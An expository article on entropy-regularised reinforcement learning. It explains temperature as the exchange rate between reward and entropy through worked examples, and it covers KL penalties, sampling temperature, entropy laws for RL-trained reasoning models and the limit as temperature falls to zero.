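# Temperature as the exchange rate between reward and entropy

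## What are reward, policy, entropy and temperature?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. In the textbook form, the agent's only goal is a high score. Many methods add a second term to the goal, which gives the agent credit for spreading its choices over several actions instead of settling on one. The weight on that term is the temperature, α.

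### One choice among three actions

Suppose a delivery robot must pick one of three routes, worth 3, 2 and 0 points. The points are its reward, the number that an agent is trained or assumed to maximise in expectation, meaning on average. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. "Always take the first route" is a policy, and so is choosing a route by rolling a die. If reward is all that matters, the robot should always take the first route.

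Entropy measures how spread out a policy is. For a policy π that takes action a with probability π(a), it is

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a),

the expected value of minus the log probability of the chosen action. Rare actions have a large minus-log probability and common ones a small one, so the average is high when no single action dominates. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A certain choice has an entropy of 0. A fair coin has 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.325. Ten equally likely options have 2.303 nats, which is the most that ten options can have; for n options the ceiling is log n. Only the probabilities enter the formula. Ten nearly identical routes count for as much as ten wildly different ones.

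The methods in question maximise

expected reward + α × entropy.

The reward and entropy terms must have the same unit to be added, so α is measured in reward per nat. At α = 1, the robot gets an entropy bonus of 0.693 points for choosing between two routes by a fair coin toss, regardless of the reward for each route.

One policy maximises this sum. It gives each action the probability

p(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z,

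where r(a) is the expected reward of the action and Z is the sum of exp(r(a)/α) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the softmax policy. Many papers call it the Boltzmann policy, after the formula in statistical physics that gives the probability of each state of a system at a given temperature, and the word "temperature" comes from there. For the robot it works out as follows.

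| α | Route worth 3 | Route worth 2 | Route worth 0 | Expected reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 2.87 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 2.64 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 2.30 | 0.95 |

At α = 1, the softmax policy scores 2.635 + 0.714 = 3.349. Always taking the best route scores 3, and choosing among the three routes with equal probability scores 1.667 + 1.099 = 2.765.

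A short proof that nothing beats the softmax policy needs one more quantity, the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). It is the expected log ratio of one distribution's probabilities to another's:

KL(π‖q) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/q(a)).

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, start from the divergence between an arbitrary policy and the softmax policy and rearrange its terms. For the entropy bonus, the rearrangement gives

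expected reward + α × entropy = α log Z − α KL(π‖p).

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second can only lower the total, and it is zero only when π equals p. In the robot's case, always taking the best route has a divergence of 0.349 from the softmax policy, which equals the difference between 3.349 and 3. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives the same result for a language model, with whole answers in place of routes.

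Calculus gives the same result more intuitively. At the optimum, r(a) − α log p(a) must be equal for all actions; otherwise the agent could increase the objective by moving a little probability from one action to another. For the robot at α = 1, the three sums are 3 + 0.349, 2 + 1.349 and 0 + 3.349, which all equal 3.349. The worst route is still worth taking occasionally because its low probability makes its entropy term large enough to offset its low reward.

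In this formula, the policy depends only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every route would not change it. The policy also depends on reward and temperature only through their ratio, so multiplying both by ten leaves it the same. Schulman and colleagues observe that one can therefore eliminate the temperature by rescaling the rewards. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) does this and drops α from its equations.

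### Many steps

Most problems of interest involve a sequence of choices. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, collects a reward and moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The policy now gives a set of action probabilities for each state. Reward and entropy t steps ahead are multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so they count for less the later they come. The agent maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus α × entropy, with the entropy calculated separately for each state it visits.

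The softmax form survives, with a long-run value in place of the immediate reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, set out the pair of equations that define it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the value of being in state s. V is the same α log Z that appeared in the single choice, so it already includes the credit for entropy. The best policy takes each action with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Q counts rewards from the present step but entropy only from the next step on, because the entropy of the present choice is the same whichever action is taken. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) makes this difference explicit by writing rewards and entropy as separate sums.

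Later entropy therefore affects present choices. Suppose a building has two corridors. The left one ends in one door and the right one in ten, and every door gives a reward of 5 points. With no discounting and α = 1, the left corridor is worth 5 and the right one 5 + log 10 = 7.303, so the agent turns right with probability 10/11 and is equally likely to open any of the eleven doors. The reward on the left would have to be 2.303 points higher for the agent to choose both corridors equally often. With γ = 0.9, the preference for the right corridor is slightly weaker because the ten-way choice is one step in the future, and the agent turns right 89% of the time.

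Boltzmann exploration, an older practice, also uses softmax probabilities but counts entropy only at the current step, so it would split evenly between the corridors. Haarnoja and colleagues stress in their 2017 paper that the full objective, unlike Boltzmann exploration, steers the agent towards states where it will have high entropy later.

An entropy bonus also breaks ties between policies. Without it, several policies may earn the same highest reward, and any mixture of the tied actions is equally good. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that exactly one policy is optimal at any positive temperature when the entropy bonus is replaced by a closely related term, a penalty for departing from a fixed policy.

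The objective grew out of stochastic control and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) studied problems of this type in stochastic control, the steering of systems subject to noise. Ziebart and colleagues (2008) used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward from observed behaviour. By 2017 researchers were training neural networks with this objective. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues introduced the soft actor-critic algorithm. A four-legged robot learned to walk with it in about two hours of real-world training.

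### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A common variant replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty. The designer picks a reference policy π₀, a fixed policy from which departures cost something, and the agent maximises

expected reward − α × KL(π‖π₀).

In language model training, the reference is usually the model from before the current stage of training. The solution is again a softmax, now weighted by the reference, so each action's probability is proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the base policy tilted exponentially by the reward. If the delivery robot's reference takes the worthless third route 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, then at α = 1 the robot takes the third route on 23% of its trips, against 3.5% under the plain entropy bonus. An action that the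 reference never takes keeps a probability of zero, no matter how high its reward is.

The plain bonus is the special case of an even-handed reference. If π₀ gives each of n actions the probability 1/n, then

KL(π‖π₀) = log n − H(π),

and the objective becomes expected reward + α × entropy − α log n. The last term is a constant, so the same policy is best under both. Schulman and colleagues and *Soft Q(λ)* (2026) both use this step to treat the entropy bonus as one instance of the KL penalty.

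Over many steps, the term α log n is constant only if every state offers the same number of actions and the agent cannot change how long a run lasts. The two corridors violate the first condition. Under a uniform reference, neither an even choice among ten doors nor a forced choice of one carries a penalty, so both corridors are worth 5 and the agent has no reason to favour the right one. The entropy bonus rewards having many options, while the penalty only discourages using them unevenly.

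### The temperature of training and the temperature of sampling

People who use language models know "temperature" as a different setting, one that makes the generated text more or less predictable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for each possible next token, turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. The sampling temperature, T, divides the scores before the softmax. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that T = 1 leaves the trained model unchanged, higher values push the probabilities towards uniform, lower values concentrate them on the most likely tokens, and T = 0 makes the choice deterministic.

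α is part of the training objective and affects what the model learns, while T is applied to a trained model and does not change its weights. T has no unit and does not involve reward, so a user can raise it without knowing what the model was rewarded for. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the usual way of setting T as manual adjustment by rule of thumb.

For a single choice, sampling at temperature T from a softmax policy trained at temperature α gives the same policy as training at α × T. For example, sampling the robot's α = 1 policy at T = 2 gives exactly the bottom row of the table. The match fails when the reference policy is uneven, because T flattens the reference along with the rewards. It also fails for whole texts, because in practice T acts on each token separately.

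Mattei and Loureiro give an example in which raising the temperature lowers the entropy. Their toy model writes two binary tokens, and the first is 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is close to a coin toss, and after a 0 it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature T makes the first token more likely to be 1, and so makes the second harder to predict. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the pair from about 1.08 nats to 1.05. They prove that for any one token, a higher T never lowers the entropy. The example is artificial, and they leave open how much the effect matters in real models.

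Users can no longer set T on some models. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any value other than the default. In the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes a similar error from a GPT-5 model.

### What a stable preference for variety would require

An agent that maximises reward plus α × entropy acts as though one more nat of entropy were worth α in reward. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) calls α, the temperature, a design parameter, which claims less than calling it a taste for variety. It would be right to call it a taste only if this exchange rate stayed the same when other things changed.

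If the temperature expresses a preference between reward and entropy, that preference would have to be the same across situations. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports that the temperature needs tuning for each task. Part of the reason is that tasks measure reward in different units. If one task uses points and another uses tenths of a point, their temperatures must differ to express the same underlying rate, just as a price differs between currencies. Reward scale had a large effect in the original soft actor-critic experiments, where rewards that were too small left the policy nearly uniform, and rewards that were too large soon made it nearly deterministic and stuck with a poor solution. The preference would be in doubt only if the best temperature still varied from task to task once all rewards were in a common unit.

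The rate would also have to stay the same when only the description of the options changes. If an engineer lists one of the robot's routes twice under two names, the robot gains no new option, so its willingness to give up reward for real alternatives should not change. The rate should also stay constant throughout training unless the agent's circumstances give a reason for it to change.

Finally, a preference for variety would have to persist after learning ends. A diner in a new town may try a different dish every night to find the best one, then order only that dish. Another keeps varying her order long after she knows the menu. Their behaviour may look identical during the first weeks, but only the second diner wants variety for its own sake. Soft actor-critic is often used in the first diner's way. Haarnoja and colleagues train with the entropy bonus, then advise that making the final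 policy deterministic is often beneficial. On a simulated four-legged robot, taking the mean action instead of a random draw generally earned more reward.

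## In what sense is temperature an exchange rate?

An agent that maximises expected reward plus α × entropy settles on one policy. The exchange rate between reward and entropy appears when we compare that policy with the best policies at other levels of entropy. The reward–entropy frontier F(h) is the highest expected reward that a policy with at least h nats of entropy can earn. It starts at the reward of the best action and ends at the average of all n rewards when h is log n, because only the uniform policy has that much entropy. Wherever the frontier falls, its slope is −α, where α is the temperature of the softmax policy at that point.

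### The slope of the frontier

Finding F(h) means maximising expected reward subject to H(π) ≥ h. The standard method is to move the constraint into the objective, with a multiplier that sets a price on each nat. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, α) = expected reward + α × (H(π) − h).

For a fixed α, the term −αh is constant, so the softmax policy p maximises L. If we choose α so that p has exactly h nats of entropy, p is also the best policy under the constraint. Any policy π with at least h nats has a reward no higher than L(π, α), because the entropy term added to the reward, including −αh, is not negative. Since p maximises L, L(π, α) is no higher than L(p, α), which equals the reward of p because its added term is zero. F(h) is therefore the reward of p.

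The slope follows from the envelope theorem, which describes how the best attainable value changes when a parameter of the problem changes. If h rises slightly, L changes directly, through h, and indirectly, through the new policy and the new multiplier. The indirect effects vanish to first order. The policy p already maximises L, so a small change in p makes almost no difference, and α multiplies a term that equals zero. Only the direct effect remains, and h appears in L only as −αh. Hence

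dF/dh = −α.

Direct calculation confirms that α is the exchange rate between reward and entropy. If 1/α rises by a small amount ε, expected reward rises by ε × Var(r), where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) derives this result for language models. Entropy falls by ε × Var(r)/α, so the agent gains α in reward for each nat of entropy it loses.

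The argument carries over to tasks with many steps. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) maximises expected total reward while keeping expected entropy at or above a chosen minimum, and shows that the multiplier on the entropy constraint acts as the temperature. *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized reward maximization* (2023) adds a separate coefficient for the entropy of the states the agent visits. The probability of an action in a given state is still proportional to exp(advantage/α), where the advantage is the action's value minus the state's value. *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) uses the same construction for text generation. It maximises the chance that at least one of k generated texts is correct, subject to a minimum entropy and a limit on how improbable the text may be under the original model,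 and proves that the multipliers lead to the true constrained optimum.

A single temperature also divides entropy efficiently between states. If an agent faces two choices equally often, a small one between rewards of 1 and 0 and a large one between rewards of 4 and 0, then at α = 1 it has 0.582 nats of entropy in the small choice and 0.090 in the large one. Its expected rewards add up to 0.731 + 3.928 = 4.659. Giving each choice 0.336 nats would keep total entropy the same but lower the total reward to 4.47, because adding entropy lowers reward more when the rewards are further apart. At the optimum, a small increase in entropy lowers reward by the same amount per nat in both choices.

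Physicists define temperature by the same slope. For a body with energy U and entropy S, 1/T = dS/dU, so T is the energy the body absorbs per unit of added entropy. If U is the negative of the reward R, then dR/dS = −T. Two bodies in contact exchange energy until their temperatures match, much as the small and large choices share one α. A designer can set α to any value, though, whereas a body's temperature follows from its physical state.

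### Two actions with rewards 1 and 0

With two actions, with rewards 1 and 0, the softmax policy at temperature α takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/α)). This probability is also the expected reward.

| α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) | Reward lost per nat gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.982 | 0.090 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.365 | 0.37 |
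| 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.663 | 1.35 |

When α rises from 0.5 to 1, for example, the agent loses 0.150 in reward and gains 0.217 nats of entropy, a loss of 0.69 per nat. Each figure in the last column lies between the temperatures of the two rows it compares, as it should if the slope changes smoothly between them.

The temperature is a marginal rate, the reward given up per nat for the next small amount of entropy. The average rate is lower because the earliest entropy requires giving up less reward per nat. At α = 1, the agent has given up 0.269 in reward for 0.582 nats, an average of 0.46 per nat. Starting from certainty, shifting 1% of probability to the worse action reduces reward by 0.01 and adds 0.056 nats, or 0.18 per nat. Each nat adds α to the objective, while the reward given up per additional nat rises along the frontier. The best policy is at the point where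 this marginal rate reaches α.

Near the uniform policy, the reward given up per unit of entropy gained grows without limit. The frontier's slope is −2.5 where the better action has probability 0.6, −25 at 0.51 and −250 at 0.501. This happens because shifting probability between the actions changes the reward at a constant rate but hardly changes the entropy close to an even split. Reaching the uniform policy still gives up only 0.5 in reward in total. At any finite temperature, the better action remains more probable, so the policy is never exactly uniform.

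At the other end of the frontier, tied best actions create a flat stretch. If two of the delivery robot's three routes were worth 3 points and the other 0, every split between the two good routes would earn 3 points, so the frontier would stay level from 0 to 0.693 nats. The exchange rate is zero along this stretch because adding entropy doesn't reduce the reward. No positive temperature selects a policy there, because the softmax policy divides its probability evenly between the good routes and gives some to the bad one, so it always has more than 0.693 nats.

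*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026), which applies statistical physics to agents built on language models, estimates that at low temperatures expected reward falls short of its maximum by about A × exp(−Δ/α), where Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest rewards and A is a constant. In the two-action example, A and Δ both equal 1. The formula then gives an expected reward of 0.982 at α = 0.25, which is correct to three decimals, and 0.865 at α = 0.5, where the true value is 0.881. The paper uses a separate term for the entropy that remains when several options tie for best.

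### Dependence on the scale of reward

If both rewards in the example become ten times as large, the frontier stretches tenfold vertically, so it is ten times as steep at each level of entropy. An agent that stays at α = 1 now takes the better action with probability 0.99995 and has only 0.0005 nats of entropy. To return to a probability of 0.731, it needs α = 10. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy, so an observer who sees an agent's choices but not its rewards cannot tell large rewards with a high temperature from small rewards with a low one.

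Some training methods change the unit of reward from one problem to the next. One is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training language models, which *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when only one is. With a fixed coefficient on the entropy bonus, a unit of entropy is therefore worth about 1.5 times as much original reward on the first problem as on the second.

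### A law fitted to reasoning models

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, its accuracy usually rises while its entropy falls. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a formula to this pattern:

R = −a·exp(H) + b.

R is accuracy on a separate set of validation problems, H is the average entropy per token on the training problems, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the data. The quantity exp(H) is the number of equally likely tokens that would have entropy H. It is 1 when the model is certain of the next token and 2 when the model is split evenly between two tokens. Under the law, accuracy falls by a each time exp(H) rises by one.

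Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, LLaMA and DeepSeek-Math families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the main fits, they used GRPO with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy.

The two constants were enough to fit curves of more than 200 points. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.9% in mathematics and 1.2% in programming. Both constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so a developer could estimate a large model's curve from those of smaller ones.

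The law also predicts that accuracy cannot exceed b − a, its value at zero entropy, where exp(H) is 1. With made-up values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, accuracy would be 43.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats and could never pass 50%. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) calls the relationship an "entropy-reward exchange" and interprets a as how efficiently training converts entropy into performance.

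Cui and colleagues explain the fall in entropy by a covariance. In their analysis, the advantage A of an action is a measure of how much better it does than the policy's average. Consider an update that multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × advantage), with a small step size η, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is the natural policy gradient, and to first order

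change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(a), A(a)).

If the likely actions are also the good ones, the update makes them even more likely and entropy falls. When a rare action turns out to be good, the update raises entropy. In the run where Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between how likely an action is and how good it is, the covariance stayed positive throughout and entropy kept falling. The covariance was concentrated in a few tokens. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had a mean of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

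### Is the slope of the law a temperature?

Differentiating the law gives a slope of −a·exp(H). The quantity a·exp(H) is not a temperature, although the slope, like that of the frontier, is negative and becomes steeper as entropy rises. The training objective in these runs had no entropy bonus or KL penalty, so its temperature was zero, and a policy optimal for that objective would give up no reward for entropy. Yet the fitted slope is steep at every level of entropy, and at zero entropy, where the frontier is level, it is still −a. The axes also differ, since the frontier relates reward and entropy on the same task, whereas the law relates accuracy on one set of problems to entropy per token on another.

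The frontier consists of the best policies, while the law describes the policies that a model passes through during training, which may be far from the best. In the two-action example, a policy that takes the worse action with probability 0.881 has a reward of 0.119 and an entropy of 0.365 nats. The frontier policy with the same entropy has a reward of 0.881. If training starts from the first policy, reward and entropy rise together until the two actions are equally likely. After that, further increases in reward reduce entropy.

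The covariance formula shows how the two slopes are related. Under the natural policy gradient, expected reward rises by about η × Var(r) per update, so the slope of the training path is

dR/dH = −Var(r) / Cov(log π(a), r(a)).

For a policy on the frontier, log π(a) equals r(a)/α minus a constant, so the covariance is Var(r)/α and the slope is −α. For other policies, the slope can take any value and either sign. The bad policy in the example starts with a slope of +0.5, meaning it gains half a point of reward for each nat of entropy it gains. A training path's slope therefore gives a temperature only where the log probabilities already increase linearly with the rewards.

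Tan and Hong analyse an idealised path of this kind. With a KL penalty, their model passes through policies proportional to π₀(a) exp(λr(a)), where π₀ is the starting policy and λ grows from 0 towards 1/α. Each of these policies is the optimum for a KL penalty with temperature 1/λ. The path therefore follows a frontier between reward and divergence from the starting policy. This coincides with the reward–entropy frontier only if the starting policy is uniform, which a language model's is not. Even then, the exchange rate would be 1/λ. Without a penalty, λ is the length of training so far, so the rate would fall as training went on, even though the objective had not changed.

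Tan and Hong also derive the law approximately, for rewards of 0 and 1 and a target policy that is always right. The KL divergence of the target from the current policy is then log(1/R), where R is the current policy's accuracy. The exponential of this divergence is 1/R, which is close to 2 − R when R is near 1, so accuracy is roughly linear in the exponential of the divergence. They then use an approximation from Cui and colleagues to replace the divergence with entropy. This accounts for the exponential form only close to perfect accuracy, and the Qwen2.5-7B model in Cui and colleagues' comparison of training methods was far from that, averaging 38.6% after training with GRPO.

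Whether the curve moves depends on which part of the algorithm changes. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLOO and PRIME, two algorithms that estimate advantages differently from GRPO, the fitted curve stayed the same. They concluded that a and b reflect the model and the data. However, two methods of their own did move the model off the curve. Clip-Cov leaves a few high-covariance tokens out of each update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. Each affects at most 0.2% of tokens. When the entropy of plain GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times as high, and accuracy also ended higher:

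| Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

Entropy and accuracy cannot both increase along a single downward-sloping curve, so the original curve was not the best attainable trade-off. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the predictability may not be universal, since other groups had seen different entropy patterns with other models and data.

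### Later tests

Some evidence supports the claim that progress stops when entropy runs out. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports that a GRPO run had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps and that its test score levelled off. Another run, which used a method that kept entropy stable, continued to improve.

A model does not have to lose entropy to improve. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, used an adjustable entropy bonus to hold the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B near its level before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook that of a run without the bonus. They also calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy during training. A law under which accuracy always rises as entropy falls would give −1 on every benchmark. The correlation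 was −0.89 on a programming benchmark, 0.05 on AIME 2025 and 0.63 on a test of instruction following. The law fails here partly because the model trained only on mathematics and some benchmarks measure other skills, but the correlations on the mathematics benchmarks were weak too.

The effect of entropy also depends on how a training method changes it. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compares adjustments to the updates from correct and incorrect answers. Adjusting updates from correct answers raised both entropy and accuracy, while adjusting those from incorrect answers lowered entropy but still improved accuracy. A uniform entropy bonus raised entropy without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026), methods that varied a limit on update size during training produced lower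 reward than the alternatives early on and higher reward later. The path from a given starting model to a high reward therefore depends partly on how that limit is scheduled.

Chen and colleagues tested the covariance formula by assigning rewards by coin flip, regardless of whether an answer was correct. The covariance is then zero on average, so the formula predicts constant entropy. But the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell when the algorithm clipped its updates, which capped the change in each token's probability, and rose without clipping. The formula ignores clipping and higher-order effects. Accuracy could improve whether entropy rose or fell, and Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no deterministic causal link between entropy and accuracy.

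Two groups tested the same formula under ordinary rewards and reached opposite conclusions. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared its estimates with the actual entropy changes in GRPO runs on three models and found correlations between 0.00 and 0.05. Their own formula, which accounts for clipping, the advantage, the token's probability and the entropy at that point in the text, reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.42. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that the covariance predicted the direction of change in 42 of 44 intervals between saved versions of their models, and the size of the change with a median error of 12.7%. They computed the covariance over the full vocabulary at each point. Hao and colleagues attribute the poor estimates to an assumption that entropy is the same across all the problems in a batch. The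 mathematics holds for small updates, but a crude estimate of the covariance can be nearly useless, so the difference in method probably explains most of the disagreement.

Yu and colleagues also provide the most direct comparison across algorithms. They trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using six objectives and the same data. The ranking by accuracy did not follow the ranking by entropy. One objective, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet the models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard test. Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy at the smaller size and KL-Cov at the larger. They ran each combination only once and used a single model family, so small differences in rank mean little.

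Measurements by Yu and colleagues suggest another reason why entropy falls as accuracy rises. Wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones for all 12 trained models, and when they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear for 10 of the models. A model that gives more right answers will then have lower average entropy even if nothing else changes. Suppose right answers have 0.2 nats per token and wrong ones 0.4. If the share of right answers rises from 40% to 70% while those values stay the same, average entropy falls from 0.32 to 0.26 nats per token.

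## What happens as the temperature is lowered to zero?

As α approaches zero, the softmax policy in most problems approaches a policy that maximises reward alone. The speed depends on the gap between the best action and the next best. When several policies tie for the highest reward, the one the agent ends up with also depends on how it computes its values.

### A single choice

Suppose one of n actions is best, and let Δ be the gap between its reward and the second-highest reward. Under the softmax policy, an action whose reward is lower than the best by g is exp(−g/α) times as likely as the best action. Since g is at least Δ for every other action, their combined probability is at most (n − 1) × exp(−Δ/α). This bound goes to zero as α does, so the probability of the best action goes to one.

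An older, cruder argument gives a bound on the lost reward that shrinks only in proportion to α. Always taking the best action earns the highest reward and has zero entropy. The softmax policy scores at least as well on reward plus α × entropy, and with n actions its entropy is at most log n, so its reward is at most α log n below the maximum. For two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the exact loss is 1/(1 + exp(1/α)), which compares with the bound of α log 2 as follows.

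| α | Exact loss | Linear bound, α log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.347 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 0.000045 | 0.069 |

At α = 0.1 the bound is about 1,500 times the true loss, but it is still useful when the gap is unknown. With two actions and a gap of Δ, the loss is Δ/(1 + exp(Δ/α)). Mistakes are rare when the gap is large and lose little reward when it is small, so the loss peaks in between, at a gap of about 1.28α, where it is 0.28α. The worst-case loss over all gaps therefore shrinks in proportion to α, as the bound does, and the loss shrinks exponentially only when the gap is fixed.

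When the gap in reward between two actions is small, the reward converges well before the policy does. If the gap is 0.01 and the temperature α is 0.1, the agent loses less than 0.005 in reward but takes the worse action 47.5% of the time. To take the better action 99% of the time, it needs a temperature of about 0.002.

### Many steps

Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove an exponential rate for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. Δ is now the smallest amount of total discounted reward that the agent can lose through one suboptimal action, if it behaves optimally afterwards. For temperatures up to 1, their bound has the form

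loss ≤ C × (1/α)ᶜ × exp(−Δ/α),

where C and c do not depend on α. The power c is larger when the optimal policy is far from the reference policy and when the discount factor is close to 1. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential and a different power of α, so no sharper analysis could improve the exponent.

The proof uses the same link between temperature and length of training as Tan and Hong's idealised path, but for problems with many steps. Müller and Cayci show that if an agent starts at the reference policy and follows the natural policy gradient in very small steps, with no entropy bonus or penalty, its policy after time t is exactly the optimal policy under a KL penalty with α = 1/t. The probability of each action grows or shrinks at a rate equal to its advantage. By the linear bound, the advantages at time t are within c/t of their final values, for some constant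 c. An action that falls short by Δ therefore loses probability at a rate of at least Δ − c/t. Adding this up from time 1 to time t gives exp(−Δ(t − 1)) × tᶜ, and substituting 1/α for t gives the bound.

This equivalence makes it harder to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour. An agent whose objective penalizes leaving its reference policy, with α = 0.1, acts exactly like one whose objective is reward alone and whose training stopped at time 10. We cannot tell from their choices alone which agent's objective favours a spread-out policy.

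In practice, an entropy-regularised agent also stops training before it reaches its own optimum. After k steps of size η, its distance from that optimum falls like exp(−αηk), while the loss due to the temperature scales like exp(−Δ/α). Lowering α reduces this loss but slows training. Setting α in proportion to 1/√k balances the two, so the total error falls exponentially in √k, whereas the earlier guarantee was only of order (log k)/k. Müller and Cayci prove that the error of the same method without an entropy term falls exponentially in k. Entropy therefore does not improve the guaranteed long-run rate when there are finitely many actions and the gradients are exact.

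### Ties

As the temperature approaches zero in a single choice, the softmax policy concentrates on one action only if there is a single best action. If several actions tie for best, the policy's limit splits the probability evenly between them, or in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy if that policy is uneven.

Ties over many steps are more complicated. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, by Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, identifies the limit for finite problems as the policy with the smallest average KL divergence from the reference policy among those that earn the highest reward. The average weights each state by how often the policy visits it, with later visits discounted.

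The proof is short. Let π* be any policy that earns the highest reward, let p be the best policy at temperature α, and write R for a policy's reward and D for its average divergence. Since p does at least as well as π* on reward minus α × divergence,

R(π*) − R(p) ≤ α × (D(π*) − D(p)).

The left side cannot be negative, so p is never further from the reference than π* is. The right side goes to zero as α does, so the limit also earns the highest reward. Müller and Cayci find the same limit and call it the generalised maximum entropy optimal policy.

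Because the divergence is an average over states, the agent may strongly favour one of two equally good actions. Suppose it chooses between a green room and a red room, then stays there for ever and presses one of two buttons at each step. In the green room both buttons give 1 point, while in the red room one gives 1 and the other gives nothing. The maximum reward is the same in both rooms, so every way of splitting the first choice is optimal. To earn that reward in the red room, however, the agent has to keep pressing the same button, which puts it 0.693 nats from a uniform reference at every step. With γ = 0.9, these penalties add up to 6.24 nats when discounted to the first choice, while the green room has none. At low temperatures the values of the rooms therefore differ by 6.24α. The softmax divides this difference by α, so the odds of choosing the green room stay at exp(6.24), or 512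 to 1 (99.8%), however low the temperature goes.

Jhaveri and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a problem with three states and two actions, also with γ = 0.9 and a uniform reference. They estimated the values with soft Q-learning, an algorithm that learns them by trial and error. Both actions were optimal in one state, yet the policy collapsed onto one of them as the temperature fell.

They also propose avoiding this with what they call the temperature decoupling gambit. The agent computes its values at one temperature and chooses its actions at a higher one. Both temperatures go to zero, but the first falls faster, so the ratio of the first to the second also goes to zero. In the demonstration, the values used α² and the actions used α. In the two-room example, the values then differ by 6.24α², which becomes 6.24α after the softmax divides by α, so the preference for green weakens as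 α falls. The agent enters the green room 65% of the time at α = 0.1, 51.6% at α = 0.01 and half the time in the limit. In general, the limit is the reference policy with all suboptimal actions removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. In the three-state problem, the method gave an even split where the ordinary one had collapsed.

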